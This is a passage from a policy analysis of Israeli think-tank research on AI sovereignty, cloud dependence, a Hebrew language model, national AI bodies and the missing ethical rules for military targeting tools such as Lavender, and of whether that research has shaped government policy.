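Microsoft has a good case. Its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and it says it has applied that principle in every country for more than two decades. The reported programme could collect millions of calls a day, far more than any list of suspects would require, and most of the people on those calls cannot vote for the government that was recording them.

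Berger also argues that nobody should count on the security establishment to restrain itself, since Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect as much as it could after failing to foresee the October 2023 attack. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and Israel's Supreme Court has faced the same limits, so a supplier may be the only outsider able to refuse. Human Rights Watch (2025) called Microsoft's decision "an important first step" and urged the company to review all its business with the Israeli authorities.

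Berger also sees risks in giving companies this role. If Microsoft objects to a surveillance programme, it is unclear whether it should also withdraw Word and Excel from the people who run it. Companies could end a programme that is lawful and justified. Security agencies might respond by avoiding private suppliers, which would remove the outside check as well as the risk. Microsoft addressed some of these concerns by disabling only particular services and giving the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. But its evidence was indirect, because it never looked at the recordings.

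An earlier Israel Democracy Institute article, *Flying Out of Microsoft's Cloud*, gives the ethical question more weight. It appeared after Microsoft opened its second investigation, and it lists cases in which Amazon had already cut off customers, including WikiLeaks in 2010 and the Israeli spyware company NSO in 2021. The article recommends appeal procedures in cloud contracts and independent infrastructure, but its main recommendation is that Israel build human rights into its security and technology policies. This could lower the risk of losing a service by giving the supplier less reason to withdraw it. Israel would also lose some intelligence, and the article doesn't estimate how much.

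### From owning infrastructure to securing access

In *Digital Sovereignty*, dated 18 December, Lorber (2025) argued that reducing foreign dependence begins with infrastructure. She described three stages in which a state first uses foreign services, then owns infrastructure on its own soil, and finally produces the core technology itself, "from chip to algorithm". She placed Israel between the first two.

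Most of her five recommendations were about building infrastructure. She wanted Israel to define cloud services, data centres and AI infrastructure as strategic national assets, reform how investors finance them, and give them priority in electricity planning. By 2050, data centres could need more than 2,000 extra megawatts at peak hours. She also wanted a hybrid of government, private and global clouds that would be subject to Israeli law, and a permanent forum to advise on policy. She saw the arrival of Nebius, a company that builds AI computing centres, as a hopeful sign. But Nebius is based in Amsterdam, so Israel would gain machines on its own territory and still depend on a foreign supplier.

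On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lorber (2026) reports in *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence* that officials also asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of approved partners. No federal law explicitly covers such restrictions on models, and the legal basis for the order was in dispute. Lorber concludes that states now have to worry less about where their data is and more about access sovereignty, meaning whether they can use the best models.

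She made five recommendations:

1. Negotiate long-term access with the US government and the leading AI companies, as a preferred partner.
2. Invest in computing infrastructure in Israel, including the ability to run advanced models locally.
3. Develop specialised models for defence, intelligence, government services and Hebrew.
4. Set up a permanent government body to track dependence on foreign AI and prepare alternatives.
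5. Make access part of national AI strategy and foreign policy, and help to write the international rules.

Lorber's paper, published on 1 July, described Fable 5 as still restricted, but the Commerce Department had lifted the controls the day before, after a security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return the day the paper appeared, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had worked with regulators on its safety systems and added a filter to block exploit attempts, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala).

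The quick reversal weakens part of Lorber's argument. She thought Washington was acting partly to preserve its technological lead, but a better safety filter does not help preserve that lead. Officials were probably more worried about misuse. Her practical point still holds, because the order covered allies as well as rivals, and the one early exemption she mentions was for infrastructure organisations inside the United States.

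The episode also shows the weakness of her first recommendation, since an administration that can impose controls overnight can break a promise of preferred access just as fast. Her second and third recommendations are more reliable because a model on Israeli computers would keep working if US policy changed. It would probably be a weaker model, and Lorber herself calls complete independence "unrealistic and undesirable". The harm from losing access to a foreign model depends on how it is used. A defence company that has to write software with an older model for three weeks loses some time, but the harm could be far greater for an army that has built a foreign model into its chain of command, as her March paper might encourage. Lorber notes that security agencies use dedicated models for sensitive information, which would limit the damage.

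### A Hebrew model

Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin attach more importance to a home-grown model in INSS's *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?* (October 2025). They argue that language models reflect their developers' outlook and that of the mostly English text they are trained on, and that Israel's digital sovereignty depends on having its own model.

Sobelman and Genkin don't expect Israel to build a model from scratch. They put the cost of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $850 million or more and that of xAI's Grok 4 at $6–9 billion, and they doubt that enough Hebrew text exists to train a large model. It is cheaper to take a model that anyone can download and train it further on Hebrew. The developers of DictaLM 2.0 did this with about 50 billion Hebrew words, and Sobelman and Genkin write that their model outperforms much larger ones. Users can run DictaLM 2.0 on their own computers,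 so sensitive data can stay in Israel and no foreign company can switch the model off.

That last advantage is the best security argument for the idea, but Sobelman and Genkin spend more time on culture and identity. Their main example is civilian, a chatbot for about 900 judges and court staff that runs on Google's Gemini. They want a model that would support "Israel's national narratives" better than foreign ones do. Intelligence officers may need the opposite, a model that gives them reasons to doubt what Israelis already believe, since the IDI article attributed much of what went wrong in October 2023 to shared assumptions.

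INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* is more open to depending on foreigners for computing power. It opposes a government committee's plan for a NIS 18 billion state-owned supercomputer with about 60,000 processors, arguing that governments are bad at running infrastructure that has to change so quickly. It would keep a modest government centre for sensitive public data and encourage American companies to build data centres in Israel with local partners, whose staff could keep the machines running if the Americans left. Shwartz Altshuler's objection applies here too, because a data centre in Israel is of little use if a company abroad can disable the software. Local staff could go on running a downloaded model such as DictaLM, but not one that needs its American developer's permission to work.

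## Have these studies shaped Israeli policy?

Israel has set up several of the AI bodies that INSS researchers wanted, but there is little public evidence that their work prompted it to do so. There is even less evidence that IDI's writing on military AI has influenced policy. The state has also not adopted the advice that would restrain its forces. Neither the IDF nor the Defense Ministry appears to have published general ethical and safety rules for military AI.

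### From plans to offices

INSS was not the only body telling the government that it needed a national plan. In May 2018, on Benjamin Netanyahu's instructions, the National Security Council appointed Isaac Ben-Israel, a former head of MAFAT, and Eviatar Matania, who had built up Israel's cyber directorate, to lead a project called the National Initiative. Netanyahu received a draft in May 2019, and the final report, with a budget of NIS 10 billion, came out in September 2020. According to Rita Golstein-Galperin (2025) in an IDI paper on AI in the public service, the report's central proposal was a dedicated government body with its own budget and authority across ministries. Antebi's memorandum made a similar proposal and appeared in Hebrew in the same month as the report.

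A second committee, led by Orna Berry, reported in December 2020 and requested about NIS 5 billion. Dolinko and Antebi write that it requested NIS 1 billion, but that is roughly the amount the government later approved, in two instalments in 2021 and 2023.

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) reported that no authorised government forum had ever discussed the National Initiative's recommendations, and that Israel still had no long-term national strategy for AI. By the end of 2023, officials had committed only 40% of the first instalment of funding, and just 11% of the part meant for high-performance computing. Some of the delay was in the defence establishment, where MAFAT had not set up the infrastructure it had promised for training large models, and signed a NIS 37 million contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model only on the last day of the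 programme's first phase. In a press release on the audit, the comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, said that a change of government was no reason to stop a plan unrelated to political disputes.

The Defense Ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration dates from December 2024, a month after the audit, according to *Fighting Israel's Wars with Artificial Intelligence* (Bohbot, 2026). The administration's head, Yaron Sherig, says it has enlisted dozens of start-ups to turn algorithms quickly into tools for soldiers.

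Netanyahu also appointed a new committee under Yaakov Nagel, a retired brigadier general. It began work in April 2025 and submitted its report on 4 August. The government adopted the report's main recommendations on 21 September in Decision 3375. The committee's secretary, Ryan Gity, wrote in The Jerusalem Post that the government had implemented them "immediately".

Golstein-Galperin found a large gap between the committee's report and the government's decision. The committee had asked for at least NIS 25 billion over five years. The government gave its new National AI Directorate NIS 120 million up to the end of 2026, less than 0.5 per cent of that sum, and about NIS 15 million a year afterwards. The money covers salaries and running costs, and some of it came from cuts to other ministries. The government left the national programme's budget to later talks with the finance minister, and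 told the directorate's future head to examine whether it needed statutory powers.

The directorate belongs to the Prime Minister's Office. Its head, Erez Askal, once commanded Unit 9900, the IDF's visual intelligence unit. JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators* reports that ministers approved his preliminary work plan on 17 May 2026. On 16 June they approved a fuller national programme, which according to Israel National News includes a goal of 100,000 AI processors, a national AI institute, a quantum computer and a national effort on AI for cybersecurity and physical machines.

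The IDF has reorganised too. Egozi's *New AI Division In IDF* describes an Information and Artificial Intelligence Division that brings together projects previously scattered across several units. It includes a unit made up largely of reservists from technology companies, because commanders had seen such people take days to solve problems that regular units had struggled with for months. On 2 December 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said he had announced new branches for AI, robotics and space, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*.

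| Proposal | Who made it | What the state had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national body for AI | National Initiative and Antebi, September 2020 | Approved the National AI Directorate in September 2025 |
| A large long-term budget | National Initiative, 2020 (NIS 10 billion); Nagel Committee, August 2025 (NIS 25 billion) | Approved about NIS 1 billion in 2021–2023, then NIS 120 million for the directorate |
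| Central oversight of defence AI | Dolinko and Antebi, 2023 | Set up the Defense Ministry's administration in December 2024 and later the IDF division |
| More computing power | INSS, January 2025 (40,000 processors); Nagel Committee, August 2025 (60,000) | Set a goal of 100,000 in June 2026 |
| Public rules for autonomous weapons | Antebi, 2018 | Apparently published none |
| An ethical code for the defence establishment | Antebi, September 2020 | Apparently published none |

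### The missing rules

Israel National News lists eight main provisions of the June 2026 programme, and none of them sets ethical or safety rules for military AI. Egozi expects the new IDF division to strengthen governance and testing, and the army may well have classified procedures already. But outsiders can't tell whether secret rules are strict or whether anyone follows them. Antebi had wanted the rules for autonomous weapons to be public.

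Civilian AI policy is only a little further ahead. In December 2023 the innovation and justice ministries published principles for regulating AI, but the State Comptroller found that the government had not approved them. Sobelman and Genkin of INSS discovered that Oxford Insights and Stanford had mistaken this document for official national policy in their international rankings. They think the mistake fully explains why Israel seemed to improve in both rankings in 2024. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* (July 2025) reported that several authorities were drafting AI rules without coordinating, and that some of the rules contradicted each other.

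Politics probably explains part of this pattern. A government can open an office without giving anything up, but if it published a limit on targeting software, courts, foreign governments and journalists could hold the army to it.

### Why a match doesn't show influence

Good evidence of influence would be a recommendation that only INSS had made and that officials showed some sign of using. INSS was not alone in calling for a central body. Ben-Israel and Matania gave Netanyahu their draft 16 months before Antebi's memorandum appeared, and even their advice had no visible effect for years. Sobelman and Genkin themselves write that most of the Nagel Committee's recommendations were not new and were consistent with both earlier committees and INSS research.

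Zamir's career may explain Israel's defence policy on AI better than any study does. He announced the Defense Ministry's AI organisation in 2023 and is now creating AI branches as chief of staff. Dolinko and Antebi were calling for central oversight in 2023, and he may have read them, but he didn't need their work to know that the army's projects were scattered.

The people involved also belong to a small community. Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, where Antebi is now a visiting researcher, published the National Initiative's report. Ideas could have passed between them in either direction long before publication.

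The studies are most likely to have influenced policy on computing power. In November 2025, Sobelman and Genkin of INSS opposed the official Nagel Committee's proposal for a state-owned supercomputer and argued that Israel should focus on the total computing power in the country, whoever owned it. The June 2026 goal can be read as referring to that total, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the government might mostly encourage private projects and remove red tape instead of building large facilities itself. The government seems to have moved towards INSS's position.

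Cost is a simpler explanation, though. The government had not set aside the money for the supercomputer, while private investors were already buying land for data centres. INSS had also recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors in January 2025, so either decision would have matched something it published that year.

The United States also influences Israeli policy. According to The Jerusalem Post, American and Israeli officials have been discussing a secure American AI site in the Negev, on land that Israel would lease to the United States. A site secured like an American military base might exclude the local partners that INSS wanted.

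### Traces in official records

Neither institute appears in the abstract of the Comptroller's report. INSS did draw on the report, which Sobelman and Genkin cite in their policy paper of 15 January 2025. The Knesset's State Control Committee discussed the report on 9 December 2024. The attendance list in *פרוטוקול מס' 164* (2024) includes officials from MAFAT and the National Security Council but no researcher from INSS or IDI.

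The clearest direct evidence comes from a Knesset subcommittee on AI that met on the day INSS published that paper. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 9* (2025) lists Sobelman and Hadas Lorber for INSS, and nobody for IDI. Officials from the Defense Ministry, Finance Ministry and National Security Council also attended. The outgoing Biden administration had just announced limits on exporting advanced chips to Israel and about 150 other countries. Sobelman told the members that depending on foreign technology was no different from depending on others for water, wheat or energy. He presented INSS's target for national computing power and said he had shown the subcommittee an INSS technology plan about a year earlier.

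INSS put its proposals to lawmakers and officials three months before the Nagel Committee began work. But the subcommittee's chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, needed little persuading. She had launched a national AI programme as innovation minister in 2022, and she opened the hearing by accusing the government of complacency. INSS was also one of many contributors, and it was Michael Eisenberg, a venture capitalist, who later made the case for putting a single body in charge.

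Neither institute appears to have had a researcher on the Nagel Committee. JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee* describes its members as experts from defence, academia and technology. According to Gity, the committee also heard from the chief executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, who had an interest in how Israel would buy computing power.

The evidence that INSS shaped policy is thin, but that doesn't prove the institute had no effect. Its unpublished advice to the government and Lorber's past work at the National Security Council would have left little public record. IDI works more publicly, but mostly on civilian technology.

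### Conferences and the press

INSS held a conference on generative AI on 30 July 2023 with people from technology companies, universities and the security industry. Its paper *Generative AI and National Security* summarises their discussion. Participants said the IDF, and Unit 8200 in particular, did not lead the country in AI as it had in cyber, because it lacked infrastructure and struggled to keep skilled people. They also complained that security organisations duplicated each other's work, and worried that relying heavily on AI would expose the army to infiltration and attack.

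One proposal was a "Manhattan Project" for AI that would recruit experts to develop the technology as well as write policy. Tamir Hayman, then INSS's managing director, closed by calling for a government strategy and a national plan because the army could not solve the problem alone. The Comptroller reached a similar conclusion 16 months later, but his staff had started their audit in June 2023, before the conference.

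Askal spoke at IDI's Eli Hurvitz Conference on Economy and Society on 2 June 2026, two weeks before ministers approved his programme. According to JNS's *Israel aims to lead next phase of AI revolution, PMO official says*, which gets his surname wrong, he called for "sovereign" infrastructure and said that Israel's advantage lay in applying AI to real-life problems. His call for sovereignty resembles what Shwartz Altshuler and Lorber have written, but governments across Europe and Asia use the same word. Ministers had already approved his preliminary plan in May, so the speech is better evidence that IDI can attract senior officials than that it changed their minds.

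Both institutes also reach officials through the press, where Shwartz Altshuler's warnings about Microsoft appeared as part of a wider public debate. Articles like hers can make a subject harder for ministers to ignore, but it is difficult to trace a decision to any one article, particularly when people such as Gity write in the same newspapers to promote the government's plans.

### Other Israeli voices

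Israeli legal scholars have gone further than either institute on AI-assisted targeting. Mimran and Dahan, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (April 2024), argue that the Gospel, Lavender and similar tools are new "means of warfare" that an army should review for legality before using. The duty comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined that treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty binds states outside it. But Mimran and Dahan point out that the UN Human Rights Committee derives a similar review from the right to life.

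Their review would cover whether a treaty or customary law forbids the tool, whether using it might break more general rules, and whether it is compatible with "the principles of humanity". They think the Gospel passes the second test because it only supports human decisions. They would bar AI systems from making decisions without human input. They also want every target, "without exceptions", to be examined by legal advisers and other experts and then approved by a second authority.

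This proposal is more useful for a system like Lavender than anything Antebi proposed, because it covers decision-support software and specifies who must check the result. But Mimran and Dahan rely on the IDF's account of what happens after the software marks someone. The IDF says Lavender only gathers intelligence, and that a "target room" with lawyers and senior officers later reviews each suggestion. Reporting on 20-second checks suggests that reviewers hurried or skipped this stage in Gaza. If they did, a rule requiring the review would help only if someone outside the chain of command could find out when it was broken.

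Social scientists have also taken up the subject. In April 2026 the Open University of Israel published *The Algorithmic War*, a volume edited by Yagil Levy, who studies relations between the army and Israeli society.

### Are the experts too close to the army?

Critics of Israel's security debate have long complained that the people who assess the army tend to come from it. The political scientists Oren Barak and Gabriel Sheffer argued that serving and retired officers, together with civilians close to them, form an informal "security network" with great influence over policy. That description fits military AI well, since retired officers run INSS, chaired the Nagel Committee and head the national directorate. Business ties matter too. Farkash-Hacohen introduced Sobelman to her subcommittee as both an INSS researcher and a senior figure at Valens, an Israeli chip company.

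The usual reply is that researchers with access know more, since much of this work is secret and an outsider might not know which units build the same tool twice or why engineers leave. Closeness also hasn't stopped INSS from criticizing the military or the government. Speakers at its conference said openly that Unit 8200 was lagging, and its researchers accused a committee chosen by the prime minister of pursuing status symbols.

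That is a good answer to the charge that insiders never criticise, but most of INSS's criticism is that Israel has too little AI or organises it badly. Many officers would agree, because the remedy is more money and better equipment. Insiders could also use their knowledge to ask how often the Gospel is wrong or how long officers spend checking its targets. Dolinko and Antebi came closest by noting gaps in the military's published policy, but they gave no error rates.
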